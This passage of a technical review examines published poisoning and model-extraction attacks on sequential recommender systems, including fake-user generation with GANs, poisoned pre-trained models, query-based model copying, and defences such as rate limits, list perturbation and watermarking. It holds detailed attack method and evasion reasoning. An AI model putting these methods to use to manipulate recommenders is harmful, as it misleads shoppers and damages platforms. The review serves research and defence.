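CREAT came first in all six rows, but its lead in the last row is only 8%, less than the 20% that Su and colleagues state for all metrics. In three rows, the second-best attack was the old rule of surrounding the target with popular items. The comparison with the 2021 work is harder to interpret because it uses the name SimAlter for the gradient attack, whereas Yue and colleagues gave that name to a baseline that alternates the target with similar items.

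The evidence for CREAT's stealth concerns individual histories. Its altered histories were indistinguishable from real ones in a two-dimensional plot, and it reduced recommendation accuracy less than rival attacks did. A defence that trains the model on deliberately altered histories cut CREAT's HR@10 on NARM by about 27%, compared with 39% and 45% for two rival attacks.

An operator who counted interactions per item might notice the attack anyway. An average product in the filtered Beauty data has about 17 interactions, and CREAT would add one from each of 2,236 users. A product that a tenth of all customers seem to have bought would probably be a bestseller, and a recommender would promote it wherever it appeared in their histories. In a separate test on Beauty that supports this, Su and colleagues removed both the distance and variety rewards, and HR@10 on NARM fell only from 0.563 to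 0.505. On MovieLens-1M it fell from 0.016 to 0.003, so careful placement mattered far more where histories were long.

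## Poisoning the pre-training stage, 2023

The earlier attacks targeted models trained on one log in a single round. Some newer recommenders are trained in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a large set of sequences. In fine-tuning, the operator continues training the same weights on the target task, often with less data. Two groups attacked the first stage in 2023. In *Poisoning Self-supervised Learning Based Sequential Recommendations*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, the attacker is an outsider who adds fake users to the pre-training data. In *Attacking Pre-trained Recommendation*, by Wu, Xie and colleagues, the attacker is a dishonest company that supplies pre-trained models to other firms.

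### What a model learns in pre-training

Self-supervised learning creates its training task from the sequences themselves. BERT4Rec predicts masked items, while CL4SRec uses a contrastive task that matches two altered copies of a history. With either task, the model learns which items belong together before the operator tunes it to predict the next purchase. Wu and colleagues use next-item prediction itself as the pre-training task.

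Fake sequences influence the model through the same tasks. Suppose an attacker wants to promote a cheap brand of earphones and gives a fake user the history [phone, case, cheap earphones, charger]. The masked task teaches the model to associate the earphones with phone accessories, whether the earphones are the hidden item or part of the context. The contrastive task promotes them less directly. If one copy of the history keeps the earphones and the other masks them, the model learns to treat a history with them much like one without them.

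### Why clean data may not remove the poison

Compare two fine-tuning runs on the same clean data, one starting from poisoned weights and the other from clean ones. Suppose the two starting points differ by d in a single weight, and the loss on the clean data is a parabola in that weight with curvature h. Each step of gradient descent at learning rate η multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh, so after k steps it is

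d · (1 − ηh)^k

With η = 0.01 and k = 100, 37% of the difference remains in a weight that the clean data constrain strongly (h = 1), and 99% remains in one that they barely constrain (h = 0.01). A neural network's loss isn't a parabola, but the clean data are likely to constrain a rare target weakly too, because few clean sequences contain it.

The choice of loss also affects how quickly clean examples lower the target's score. If training compares the correct item with the whole catalogue, every clean example lowers the target's score in proportion to the probability the model gives it, so a heavily promoted item's score falls quickly. If training compares the correct item with one randomly chosen item, the target's score falls only when the target is the item chosen.

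Some operators use prompt-tuning, which trains only a few extra vectors, called prompts, that go in front of each user's history. The pre-trained weights stay frozen, so any poison in them remains.

All this assumes that the operator fine-tunes on clean data. An operator who uses the same log for pre-training and fine-tuning trains on the fake sequences twice.

### Generated shoppers

Later papers call the attack by Wang, Liu and colleagues SSL-attack, after self-supervised learning. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's architecture or weights, or send it any queries. The copying attack of 2021 needed much more, including hundreds of thousands of ranked lists. SSL-attack does require some real histories, because it uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns by comparing real examples with fake ones.

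A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G turns random numbers z into a fake sequence, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that a sequence is real. In the standard form they compete over one quantity:

min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a real sequence and E is an average. The discriminator improves at telling the two apart, and the generator improves at fooling it.

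This works well for images, but a sequence generator has to pick items, and an item can't be changed slightly. *On Detecting Data Pollution Attacks On Recommender Systems Using Sequential GANs* (2020) explains that the gradient is undefined at this step, so the discriminator can't pass a correction back to the generator. SeqGAN (2017), which Wang, Liu and colleagues cite, avoids the problem by using reinforcement learning. It treats the discriminator's output as a reward and makes rewarded choices more likely.

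Suppose the generator has produced a phone and will next pick a case with probability 0.6 or a garden hose with probability 0.4. The discriminator gives the sequence with the case a 0.9 chance of being real and the one with the hose 0.1. The average reward is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The gradient for each item's score is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.19 for the case and 0.4 × (−0.48) = −0.19 for the hose. Training therefore makes the generator more likely to pick the case after a phone and less likely to pick the hose.

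A discriminator rewards only realism, so the attack needs another way to promote the target item. According to Zhao and colleagues, SSL-attack sets the target item as the label, the answer the model should predict, which guarantees that every fake sequence includes it. For example, a generated history of a phone, a case and a charger might lead to the cheap earphones.

In 2021, Yue and colleagues instead surrounded the target with items that seemed unlikely to lead to it. Plausible companions have the advantage of teaching the model to recommend the target in situations that real customers are in. They also have little downside when the target is rare, because the choice of companion then hardly affects how much each fake example raises the target's score.

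Wang, Liu and colleagues report that the attack works with very few fake users on mainstream self-supervised recommenders and commonly used datasets. Zhao and colleagues cite the paper for the three Amazon datasets they use (Beauty, Sports and Outdoors, and Toys and Games) and as an example of the usual limit of 1% fake users. On the filtered version of Beauty, that limit allows 224 fake accounts.

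Wang, Liu and colleagues also conclude that platforms would find the attack hard to detect and defend against. Realistic sequences should get past a filter that looks for odd combinations of items. But operators can screen accounts at registration, before any sequence exists. Counting interactions per item could also expose the attack, as it could with CREAT, even if each history looked natural.

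### What "thousands of times" can mean

The headline result is that real users received the target "more than thousands of times" as often as before. This sounds enormous, but a ratio says little about how many people see an item. An item can't reach more than 100% of users. If an attack multiplies its exposure by 2,000, the item must have started at no more than 1/2,000, or 0.05%. The final exposure could still be almost anything:

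| Exposure before | Exposure after | Ratio | Extra users per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.2% | 2,000 | 1,999 |
| 0.04% | 80% | 2,000 | 799,600 |
| 5% | 20% | 4 | 150,000 |

A seller would much prefer the last row to the first. Ratios are also unstable when the baseline is tiny. If only one of 20,000 test users sees the target before the attack, having one more user see it beforehand would halve the ratio, even though the attack is the same.

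In an independent 2025 test by Zhao and colleagues, SSL-attack with 1% fake users on Beauty raised the HR@10 of an unpopular target on SASRec from 0.0001 to 0.0245, or from about two users to about 548. The ratio is 245, but because the baseline is rounded, it could be anywhere from 163 to 490. On CL4SRec, the target's HR@10 rose from zero, to four decimal places, to 0.0267, so a ratio would be meaningless. The model's HR@10 for users' real next purchases fell by about half, from 0.0756 to 0.0372, which an operator would almost certainly notice.

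The attack therefore promotes items, but this test does not show whether pre-training contributes much. SASRec has no self-supervised objective of this kind, yet the attack promoted its target item almost as well there as in CL4SRec. CL4SRec, as originally described, trains its contrastive objective alongside next-item prediction and has no separate tuning stage. The main reason to worry about poisoned pre-training is that the poison might survive later tuning on clean data, and these results do not show that SSL-attack's poison does.

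*Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) argues that contrastive learning itself makes recommenders in general more susceptible to poisoning. The suspected cause, according to a survey by Wang, Gao and colleagues, is that a strong contrastive loss spreads users' and items' vectors evenly through the available space, which leaves the model more open to attack. The similar scores on SASRec and CL4SRec offer little support for that idea in sequential models, although one dataset and one attack can't settle the question.

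### When the supplier is the attacker

Wu and colleagues measured how much of the poisoning remains after fine-tuning on clean data. Their attacker trains a SASRec model on its own customers' data and supplies it to a smaller shopping platform. They split two online shopping logs, CIKM and AliEC, assigning users with at least ten interactions to the attacker and the rest to the platform. On CIKM, this gave the attacker about 2 million clicks and the platform 200,000.

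The attacker starts from real sequences. When a user's next item is in the same category as one of the 300 target items, the attacker replaces it with a target from that category half the time. For example, a customer who bought one brand of earphones appears to have bought another. Everything before that purchase is genuine, so the sequences stay realistic without a GAN. The attacker can do this for all users or only for a chosen group, such as men.

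Wu and colleagues give no units for their hit rates, but some exceed 1, so they can't be shares of users. They make sense as percentages. With 300 targets competing for five places, an average target can appear in at most 5/300, or 1.67%, of the lists, and the highest figure they report is 1.649. Multiplying a percentage by 300 then gives the average number of targets in a five-item list:

| | CIKM, all users | AliEC, all users | CIKM, men | AliEC, aged 20 to 30 |
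|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pre-trained model | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| Attacked model as supplied | 1.95 | 2.37 | 2.27 | 0.82 |
| Attacked model after clean fine-tuning | 1.37 | 1.92 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

In the first column, nearly two in five recommendations were for targets, and 70% of that effect remained after fine-tuning. The share remaining was 81% in the second column, 4% in the third and 100% in the fourth. Wu and colleagues call fine-tuning a relatively good defence, but only the third result, for men on CIKM, supports this.

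The amount of clean data may explain part of the difference. Wu and colleagues use a loss that compares the correct item with another item, and they tune at a tenth of the learning rate used in pre-training. If training draws that other item at random, once per click, each of CIKM's 130,000 items comes up at most 1.5 times on average in a pass through the platform's data. AliEC has 109,000 items but only 30,000 clicks on its platform, so a given target comes up about once in four passes and the model has little chance to unlearn it. But the amount of clean data can't explain why the attack on all CIKM users survived while the attack on men largely disappeared.

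The relative increase in exposure also depends heavily on the baseline. The same attack on all CIKM users produced about 325 times the exposure of the clean pre-trained model, and about 3,245 times that of a model trained only on the platform's own data.

For platforms that use prompt-tuning, Wu and colleagues designed a version in three steps:

1. Pre-train a clean model.
2. Freeze it and train prompts on the supplier's own data, to imitate what the platform will do later.
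3. Freeze the prompts and train the model on the altered sequences, so that it learns to promote the targets when it receives prompts of that kind.

The prompts depend on details such as age and gender, so this version can single out a group more precisely. After the platform trained its own prompts on clean data, men on CIKM still saw an average of 2.18 targets in five recommendations, compared with 0.19 for other users. When the platform also used the supplier's prompts, AliEC users aged 20 to 30 saw 4.95 targets in five, enough that they would probably notice.

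None of this carries over directly to an outsider with a few hundred accounts. The supplier controls all the pre-training data and can change half of the eligible answers, which is far more poison than an outsider could add with fake users numbering 1% of the real ones. Wu and colleagues mention that fake users might poison a supplier's model without the supplier's knowledge, but they don't test this.

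A platform also has strong reason to keep using a poisoned model, because the attacked models were six to eight times as accurate as the one trained on the platform's own data. Wu and colleagues present this as evidence that the attack is hard to notice, though a comparison with the clean pre-trained model would be a better measure of the damage.

The platform cannot filter out suspicious sequences because it never sees the supplier's data. Wu and colleagues tried comparing models instead. The platform trains a model on its own data, calculates how much more often the supplied model recommends each item, and uses a clustering algorithm to divide the items into normal and suspicious. For the attack on all CIKM users, this method found 40% of the targets, and 56% of the items it flagged were targets. On AliEC it found 16% of the targets. Against the three-step attack, it found 4% of the targets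 on CIKM and none on AliEC. An honest supplier's model would also recommend many items far more often than the platform's own model, because it was trained on much more data.

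## Closer copies with less data, 2024 to 2026

In Yue and colleagues' main tests in 2021, copies trained on autoregressive histories shared 29% to 75% of the victim's top ten recommendations. Four later methods produce closer copies, one of them with a fifth of the queries. Only two of the four papers then use the copy to attack the victim, and only one of those poisons the victim with fake users.

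### A few real histories

An attacker might obtain a small part of the victim's log, for instance through a leak. Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Few-shot Model Extraction Attacks against Sequential Recommender Systems*, assume the attacker has at most 10% of the log but don't say how the attacker gets it. The attacker uses these histories to learn how real customers respond to recommendations, not to train the copy.

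Suppose a real customer bought a phone, a charger and a garden hose. The attacker submits [phone] to the victim recommender and finds the charger on its list of 100 items, so this purchase is an example of picking from the list. The hose is not on the list returned for [phone, charger], so that purchase is an example of ignoring the list. The attacker trains two small models on many such examples. A switch predicts whether the next item will come from the list or from the wider catalogue, and a sampler predicts which listed item the customer will choose. The attacker uses both models to generate fake histories, whereas the 2021 method drew each next item from the list with equal probability.

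With 5,000 made-up histories, Agreement@10 averaged 0.643 over three datasets and three victims, compared with 0.570 for the 2021 method in the same experiments. About three-quarters of the improvement came from Amazon Beauty, where agreement with NARM rose from 0.410 to 0.651. Using 1% of the log there, or about 400 customers, gave 0.618. Zhang and Liu also added a loss term that corrects items the copy ranks too high or too low, but on MovieLens-1M it raised agreement with NARM only from 0.749 to 0.752.

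The switch probably helped more than the sampler. On Beauty, the sampler scored 0.53 to 0.56 and the switch scored 0.70 to 0.81. If these scores are areas under the ROC curve, as their label suggests, guessing would score 0.5. Each time the switch draws from the catalogue, it adds an item to the history that the victim might never have recommended. The 2021 method's likely weakness on Beauty was poor coverage of the catalogue.

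The budget of 5,000 covers only the made-up histories, but sorting the real ones also takes requests. A tenth of the Steam log is roughly 400,000 interactions, and checking each one against the victim's list would take more requests than the 250,000 needed for all the made-up histories.

### Histories that expose the copy's mistakes

Wang, Su and colleagues give their attacker no real data and, in the main tests, only 1,000 queries. They don't define a query, but it is presumably a whole history, as in 2021. Their method, Sim4Rec, starts with histories built from the victim's lists. It then corrects two faults they had found in such histories, a bias towards popular items and constant repetition. A listed item gets a weight of 1 if the attacker has never used it, 1/2 if once and 1/3 if twice, and a separate formula covers more frequent items. The weight halves if the item is already in the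 current history. A cable that has never come up is therefore six times as likely to be drawn as a charger that has come up twice, including once in the current history.

The attacker then trains a generator, a small recurrent network, to produce histories like these. In the last stage, the attacker trains the generator and the copy against each other. The generator is rewarded for histories on which the copy's output differs from the victim's, and the copy trains on those histories until the outputs match. This concentrates the queries on histories that the copy gets wrong.

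Sim4Rec also replaces the 2021 loss, which only required each listed item to beat its neighbour and one random competitor by a fixed margin. Let s₁ to s_K be the copy's scores for the listed items, in the victim's order, and n₁ to n_N its scores for N unlisted ones. Training maximises

p = Π exp(s_k) / (Σ exp(s_i) + Σ exp(n_j))

where the product runs over k from 1 to K, the first sum over i from k to K and the second over all the unlisted items. This is the probability of drawing the listed items in exactly the victim's order, if higher-scoring items are more likely to be drawn. Take a phone case, a charger and earphones with scores of 2.0, 2.3 and 1.0, and three unlisted items at 0.2, 1.1 and 0.8. The probability is 0.28 × 0.52 × 0.30, or 0.043. Scores of 2.6, 2.1 and 1.3 would bring the 2021 loss to zero and end the training, but here they raise the probability only to 0.069, so the copy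 keeps improving.

Sim4Rec helped most with SASRec. On MovieLens-1M, its copy reached an Agreement@10 of 0.723, against 0.502 for the 2021 method at the same budget. The difference was larger when the attacker guessed the architecture wrongly. For a NARM copy of SASRec, agreement rose from 0.354 to 0.644 on MovieLens-1M and from 0.187 to 0.579 on Steam, so keeping the architecture secret protects a site less than results from the 2021 method suggested.

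Wang, Su and colleagues tested the method with parts removed. Removing the initial stage of weighted histories and generator training lowered Agreement@10 the most, by 0.147 on average. Removing the competition lowered it by 0.065.

### A language model as the customer

LLM4MEA, by Zhao, Jing and colleagues, uses a language model to simulate a customer. The model is given the titles of the recommended items, which the attacker must be able to read, and picks the ones that fit the simulated customer's preferences. A long history would overload the prompt, so the prompt includes only the first and last few items. Once the history reaches a set length, the model also writes a summary of the customer's preferences, which guides its later choices. The attacker shuffles every list beforehand because the model tends to pick items near the top. When it was given 100 unrelated products, 70% of its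 choices came from the first 30 positions.

Attacking NARM on Beauty with GPT-4o-mini used 102 million tokens and cost only $7.69 when the model chose five items at a time, or about $38 when it chose one at a time. Three small open models did nearly as well, with an Agreement@10 between 0.603 and 0.634, compared with 0.639 for GPT-4o-mini.

The attacker also adds histories of random items, enough to cover 90% of the catalogue. For a catalogue of N items, this takes about N × ln 10, or 2.3N, random draws. Beauty would need about 125,600 draws, or about 2,500 histories of 50 items. If these count towards the budget of 5,000, about half of the histories for Beauty are made without a language model.

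Most of the improvement over the 2021 method seems to come from the random histories. Averaged over three datasets and three victims, Agreement@10 was 0.565 for the 2021 method, 0.595 with the language model alone and 0.697 with the random histories added. Zhao, Jing and colleagues didn't try adding random histories to the 2021 method, which would have shown whether the language model is needed. Purely random queries averaged 0.627, and for BERT4Rec they beat LLM4MEA on both Beauty and Games, another set of Amazon reviews.

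Real data doesn't always help. On the Beauty dataset, giving the attacker short histories from a few real users improved the 2021 method's results for all three victims but worsened LLM4MEA's for all three, with NARM dropping from 0.639 to 0.592. Even querying NARM with a sample of real histories gave only 0.605. Real customers mostly buy popular items, so their histories miss much of a large catalogue.

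*BECOME* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also spreads queries more widely. It limits how often each item appears and periodically checks the victim to decide where to direct the remaining queries.

### Turning ranks into weights

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, keep the 2021 way of building histories and change what the copy learns from each list. They start from the psychological finding that people pay most attention to the top of a list. The item in position j gets the value v(j) = α^(j−1), with α a little below 1, and a softmax turns these values into weights that add up to 1:

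p(j) = exp(v(j)/τ) / Σ exp(v(i)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how uneven the weights are. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these weights and the copy's score distribution, and keeps the 2021 loss as a second term.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the idea with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a list of three. Their actual settings, α = 0.97 and τ = 0.5, give 0.35, 0.33 and 0.31. On a list of 100, first place would get 3.3% of the weight, tenth place 2.1% and last place 0.5%. Agreement was lower when they made attention fade faster, with α = 0.7. Weights that fall slowly therefore worked better in the experiments, which is weak support for the psychological reasoning behind the weights.

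The weights depend only on rank, so every list gets the same set. The copy has a smoother target to learn, but this method, like the 2021 loss, can't recover the victim's real scores.

### How close the copies came

Each cell below gives Agreement@10 for the 2021 method and then for the new one, both as reported in the same paper. The copy always has the same architecture as the victim.

| Study and dataset | NARM | SASRec | BERT4Rec | List length | Query budget |
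|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Liu, MovieLens-1M | 0.740 → 0.752 | 0.664 → 0.733 | 0.605 → 0.609 | 100 | 5,000 histories, plus 10% of the log |
| Same, Steam | 0.698 → 0.769 | 0.704 → 0.711 | 0.664 → 0.669 | 100 | Same |
| Same, Beauty | 0.410 → 0.651 | 0.361 → 0.371 | 0.285 → 0.520 | 100 | Same |
| Sim4Rec, MovieLens-1M | 0.689 → 0.710 | 0.502 → 0.723 | Not tested | 100 | 1,000, unit undefined |
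| Sim4Rec, Steam | 0.611 → 0.642 | 0.502 → 0.645 | Not tested | 100 | Same |
| Sim4Rec, Beauty | 0.364 → 0.398 | 0.125 → 0.242 | Not tested | 100 | Same |
| LLM4MEA, Games | 0.607 → 0.673 | 0.608 → 0.712 | 0.467 → 0.512 | 100 | 5,000 histories |
| LLM4MEA, Steam | 0.748 → 0.781 | 0.763 → 0.807 | 0.729 → 0.754 | 100 | Same |
| LLM4MEA, Beauty | 0.321 → 0.639 | 0.597 → 0.720 | 0.244 → 0.674 | 100 | Same |
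| Fading attention, MovieLens-1M | 0.747 → 0.757 | 0.662 → 0.724 | 0.581 → 0.631 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Fading attention, Steam | 0.722 → 0.763 | 0.702 → 0.782 | 0.607 → 0.721 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Fading attention, Beauty | 0.381 → 0.468 | 0.423 → 0.433 | 0.342 → 0.362 | Not stated | Not stated |

Scores can be compared fairly only within a cell. The 2021 method's score against SASRec on Beauty ranges from 0.125 to 0.597, a difference larger than any of the improvements. LLM4MEA's 0.720 and Sim4Rec's 0.242 don't show that a language model makes copies three times as close, because the two papers trained different victims and allowed different numbers of queries.

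Even the paired figures in the last three rows need careful reading. On MovieLens-1M and Steam, Zhang and colleagues give four baseline rows that match the 2021 paper's scores to the last digit, but their victim models' scores differ from that paper's. They seem to have compared copies of their own victims with the 2021 paper's copies of different victims. A fifth baseline row, BERT4Rec on Steam, matches except for Agreement@10, which is 0.607 instead of the 2021 paper's 0.667. If 0.607 is a transcription error, the improvement shrinks from 0.114 to 0.054.

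### Does a closer copy make a better attack?

For an attacker, a copy's agreement with the original recommender matters only if it leads to more recommendations of the target item. Neither Zhang and Liu nor Zhao, Jing and colleagues test whether it does. They measure agreement and ranking accuracy but don't use the copies in an attack.

Zhang and colleagues test profile pollution. Their procedure only extends existing histories, although they sometimes call it poisoning and list the fake-user numbers of the 2021 attack among their settings. On MovieLens-1M with BERT4Rec, switching to the closer copy raised the attack's success rate from 0.817 to 0.837. Keeping the old copy but choosing the added items more carefully raised it only to 0.819. A closer copy therefore helps with pollution, but not by much when the attack already works well. The more careful choice of items also relies on logs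 of which items customers view or buy together, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the attacker has no data.

Only Wang, Su and colleagues test fake users. They took two existing attacks, LOKI and a gradient-based one, and replaced the surrogate in each with copies of SASRec made by different extraction methods. The victim was also SASRec. They report that the poisoned victim recommended the target more often when the copy was closer. LOKI did about as well with a Sim4Rec copy as with its original surrogate, which was trained on the real data.

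By contrast, a closer copy seemed to make little difference to the 2021 poisoning attack, which used its copy only to choose filler items. LOKI simulates retraining, so a poor copy should weaken it more. This doesn't explain why the gradient-based attack also improved with closer copies.

The evidence is thin because it comes from one paper, which tests one architecture and a handful of extraction methods and plots the results without printing the values. The methods also differ in more than how closely their copies agree with the target model. LOKI needs a log of histories, and if the attacker uses the made-up histories as that log, more realistic ones could improve the attack even if the copy were no closer to the target. A cleaner test would train several copies on the same histories, stop some of them early, and compare the attacks designed on each.

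### Slowing the copying down

None of these papers tests a rate limit, but their results at different query budgets suggest how well one might work. With 1,000 queries, Sim4Rec copied SASRec on MovieLens-1M more closely than Yue and colleagues had with 5,000. On Beauty, a SASRec copy of NARM reached 0.369 with 1,000 queries and 0.374 with 2,000, so halving the attacker's budget would have made almost no difference. A much tighter limit might help, since with 500 queries, Agreement@10 for a NARM copy of SASRec on Beauty was 0.109 for Sim4Rec and close to zero for the other methods.

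A site would have to limit requests rather than histories. If each account could make 200 requests a day, 100 accounts would need ten days to obtain 1,000 histories of 200 items each. That is inconvenient, but someone who intends to poison the site needs fake accounts anyway.

Shorter lists are easier to justify because a site that returned only the top ten would keep the same HR@10. But they give only partial protection, since Zhang and Liu found that agreement fell only modestly as the list got shorter, and that their attack still worked with 50 items.

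Detecting the queries themselves is harder. Defenders of image classifiers look for inputs unlike the training data, but Zhang and Chen point out that an attacker can evade such a filter by changing the pattern of the queries. Zhang and Liu leave anomaly detection for future work. The newer attacks may be easier to detect, since LLM4MEA depends heavily on histories of random products. A filter that caught only those histories would reduce LLM4MEA's agreement with NARM on Beauty from 0.639 to about 0.400, the score without them.

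### Misleading the copy

A site can also alter the lists it returns. Zhao, Jing and colleagues replaced 10% of the items on every list with random ones. Against NARM on Beauty, Agreement@10 fell from 0.639 to 0.448 for LLM4MEA and from 0.626 to 0.356 for random queries, but barely changed for the 2021 method, from 0.321 to 0.323.

They call the effect on recommendations "slight" but give no figure. If the replaced positions are spread evenly over the list, one in ten correct recommendations is lost, which few shops would consider slight. An operator could put the random items only in positions that customers never see, but then it could just as well stop sending those positions.

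Zhang and Chen take a more deliberate approach, called gradient-based ranking optimization (GRO), in which the operator trains the victim to produce lists that are hard to learn from. During training, a student model plays the attacker and tries to copy the victim's lists. For each position i, GRO uses the student's gradient to find the item whose presence there would most increase the student's loss. If a_i is the item the victim now ranks at position i and b_i is the disruptive one, the victim's training includes the extra loss

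L_swap = (1/k) Σ max(0, s(a_i) − s(b_i) + m)

where s is the victim's score, k is the list length and m is a margin. This pushes the disruptive item above the current one. The ordinary training loss pulls the other way and keeps the recommendations useful, and the operator has to find the right balance for each dataset. The best weight for the extra loss was 0.001 on Steam and 1.0 on MovieLens-20M.

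Zhang and Chen compared GRO with shuffling the list and with reversing it, against an attacker with 3,000 histories. On both MovieLens datasets, GRO kept the victim more accurate than either alternative and left the attacker with the least accurate copy. On Steam, GRO reduced the victim's accuracy slightly more than shuffling and reversing did, but those two failed to stop the copying. Reversing also stopped working on MovieLens-1M once the attacker had 5,000 histories.

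These tests measure how well the copy recommends, not how closely it agrees with the victim. The two measures can diverge, as they did for the 2021 copies, so GRO's value against poisoning remains unclear. GRO also predates Sim4Rec and LLM4MEA and was tested only against the 2021 attack.

### Marking a copied model

A watermark lets the owner of a model recognise a stolen copy. *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique for marking text from language models. A secret key divides the catalogue into green and red items. The division changes with each interaction history, and similar items tend to share a colour. The recommender adds a small bonus to the scores of green items already near the top of the ranking, and the bonus shrinks when the model is confident. No single list looks unusual, but over thousands of lists green items appear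 more often than they would without the watermark. Detecting this requires the key, which identifies the green items.

The measured loss in accuracy is small. The largest was for NARM on MovieLens-1M, where HR@10 over the full catalogue fell from 27.56% to 26.29%. SASRec lost 0.04 percentage points on the same data. On Beauty, HR@10 rose by more than a tenth for two of the three models, which suggests that ordinary variation between training runs is larger than most of these losses. However, a bad setting reduces accuracy much more. When only the top 30 items could receive the bonus, BERT4Rec's HR@10 on MovieLens-1M dropped to 9.72%, about half its normal level.

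The watermark makes copies less faithful but does not prevent copying. In copies made with the 2021 method, the watermark reduced Agreement@10 from 0.424 to 0.326 for SASRec and from 0.498 to 0.419 for BERT4Rec. However, the copy of the marked BERT4Rec predicted real purchases slightly better than the copy of the unmarked one.

To prove ownership, the owner counts the green items among N recommendations from the suspect model and calculates

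Z = (p − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ)/N)

where p is the share of green items in the recommendations and γ their share of the catalogue. Zhou and colleagues treat a Z above 4 as proof. Marking SASRec on MovieLens-1M raised the green share of its top 20 from 33.9% to 58.7%, far beyond the threshold. Copies carry a fainter mark, with Z at 5.1 for BERT4Rec and 6.5 for SASRec.

Those last two values are less conclusive than they look. With γ at the stated 33% and 20 recommendations for each of 6,040 users, the formula gives the original, unmarked SASRec a Z of 6.9, so the test would wrongly flag an unmarked model. The formula treats every recommendation as an independent draw, but similar items share a colour and often appear together. An owner would need to compare the suspected model with several unmarked ones before accusing anyone.

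Methods for proving that a recommender was stolen are of little use against poisoning, because the owner has to query the suspected copy and count the results that suggest copying. The owner can do this when a company launches a stolen recommender to the public, but a poisoner keeps the copy on a private computer and sends the victim's site only fake purchase histories.

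## Fake sequences that try to preserve accuracy, 2025

A site can monitor the accuracy of its own recommender, though not that of the attacker's surrogate model, and a sharp drop after retraining suggests that something is wrong with the new data. *FedRecAttack* (2022), an attack on recommenders trained across users' own devices, treats such a drop as one of the signs defenders look for. Du and colleagues give attackers a second reason to avoid it: only an accurate recommender can promote an item to a large audience.

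Zhao and colleagues designed their 2025 attack, Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Sequential Poisoning (DDSP), to preserve the victim's accuracy. It changes the loss that the attacker uses to train the surrogate and how the surrogate generates fake sequences. They report that DDSP promotes the target more than rival attacks do and reduces the victim's accuracy less.

### Why promoting one item can demote others

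The surrogate scores an item for a user by taking the dot product of the user's vector e_u and the item's vector e_i, s_i = e_u · e_i. Ordinary training moves e_i towards e_u if the user chose the item and away from e_u if not.

An attacker who wants to promote target t adds a second loss. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, treat the target as the right answer for every user:

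L_list = −Σ log( exp(s_t) / Σ exp(s_i) )

Another version compares the target with each item i on the user's current top-K list:

L_pair = Σ g(s_i − s_t), where g(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x/b))

The function g is close to 1 when the listed item is far ahead of the target and close to 0 when it is far behind. The width b sets how quickly it changes. Zhao and colleagues' objection to L_pair takes four steps:

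1. The slope of g, written g′, is always positive, so a higher score for a listed item means a higher loss.
2. Because s_i is e_u · e_i, the gradient for the listed item's vector is g′ · e_u.
3. Training steps against the gradient, so the new vector is e_i − α · g′ · e_u, where α is the learning rate. The listed item moves away from the user.
4. The sign is reversed for the target, which moves towards the user.

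L_list has the same effect, which is strongest for the items with the highest scores. Since the list probably includes items the user wants, the attack loss lowers some of the scores that the recommendation loss raises.

Some earlier attacks have this problem to a lesser degree. Zhao and colleagues cite *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) as a source for L_pair, but that paper's formula compares the target only with the lowest-scoring item on the list. In its basic form, the formula stops promoting the target once the target is on the list. *PARL* (2024), an attack on recommenders that use reinforcement learning, explicitly tries to raise the target's ranking while keeping the other items' rankings fixed.

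### Bringing the target level with the list

DDSP replaces these losses with the squared difference between the scores:

L_atk = Σ (s_i − s_t)²

Suppose a user's list contains a phone case and a charger, and the target is a brand of earphones. To keep the arithmetic simple, hold the user's vector fixed at length 1 and use a learning rate of 0.1. If the case scores 3 and the earphones score 0, the gradient for the case's score is 2 × 3 = 6, so one step lowers it by 0.6. The table shows one step from two starting points:

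| | Phone case | Charger | Earphones (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target starts behind | 3.0 → 2.4 | 2.0 → 1.6 | 0 → 1.0 |
| Target starts ahead | 2.5 → 2.6 | 2.0 → 2.2 | 3.0 → 2.7 |

Zhao and colleagues call this loss "dual-promotion" because they say it promotes both the target and the preferred items. But within each pair, it raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount, so it can't promote both. When the target starts with a lower score, as an unpopular item almost always does, the squared loss pushes the preferred items down just as L_pair does. Their derivation includes this step, but their discussion of it mentions only that the target rises.

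The two losses differ once the target has overtaken the other items. L_pair would keep raising the earphones' score and lowering the scores of the case and the charger, though more and more weakly, while the squared loss reverses direction. If the listed items' scores stayed fixed, the target would settle at their average, somewhere in the middle of the list. That suits a seller whose item needs to be on the list but not at the top.

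The "preferred items" are the surrogate's own top recommendations, not items the user is known to want. Even a clean SASRec trained on the whole Amazon Beauty log ranks the user's next purchase in its top ten for only 7.7% of users. Most items on these lists are therefore wrong predictions, and moving them up or down doesn't change measured accuracy.

A larger gap in the argument is that the operator trains the victim model with an ordinary recommendation loss, not the attack loss, on a log that contains fake sequences. The conflict that Zhao and colleagues describe occurs on the attacker's computer, and it can affect the victim model only by changing which fake sequences the surrogate generates.

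### Giving the target suitable neighbours

Two items can have equal scores for one user and still have little in common. DDSP therefore adds a contrastive term that works on the items' own vectors:

L_reg = −Σ log( exp(e_t · e_i / τ) / Σ exp(e_t · e_k / τ) )

Here i runs over the listed items and k over the catalogue. If the vectors have length 1, each product is a cosine similarity. The temperature τ is 0.2, which exaggerates small differences. If the earphones have a similarity of 0.5 to the phone case on the list, 0 to a kettle and −0.2 to a garden hose, dividing by τ and exponentiating gives 12.2, 1 and 0.37. The case then has 90% of the total, and the loss is 0.11. If the similarity to the case were also 0, its share would be 42% and the loss 0.86. Training moves the earphones' vector towards the case's and away from the other two.

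The surrogate trains on everything at once:

L = L_rec + L_atk + 0.01 · L_reg

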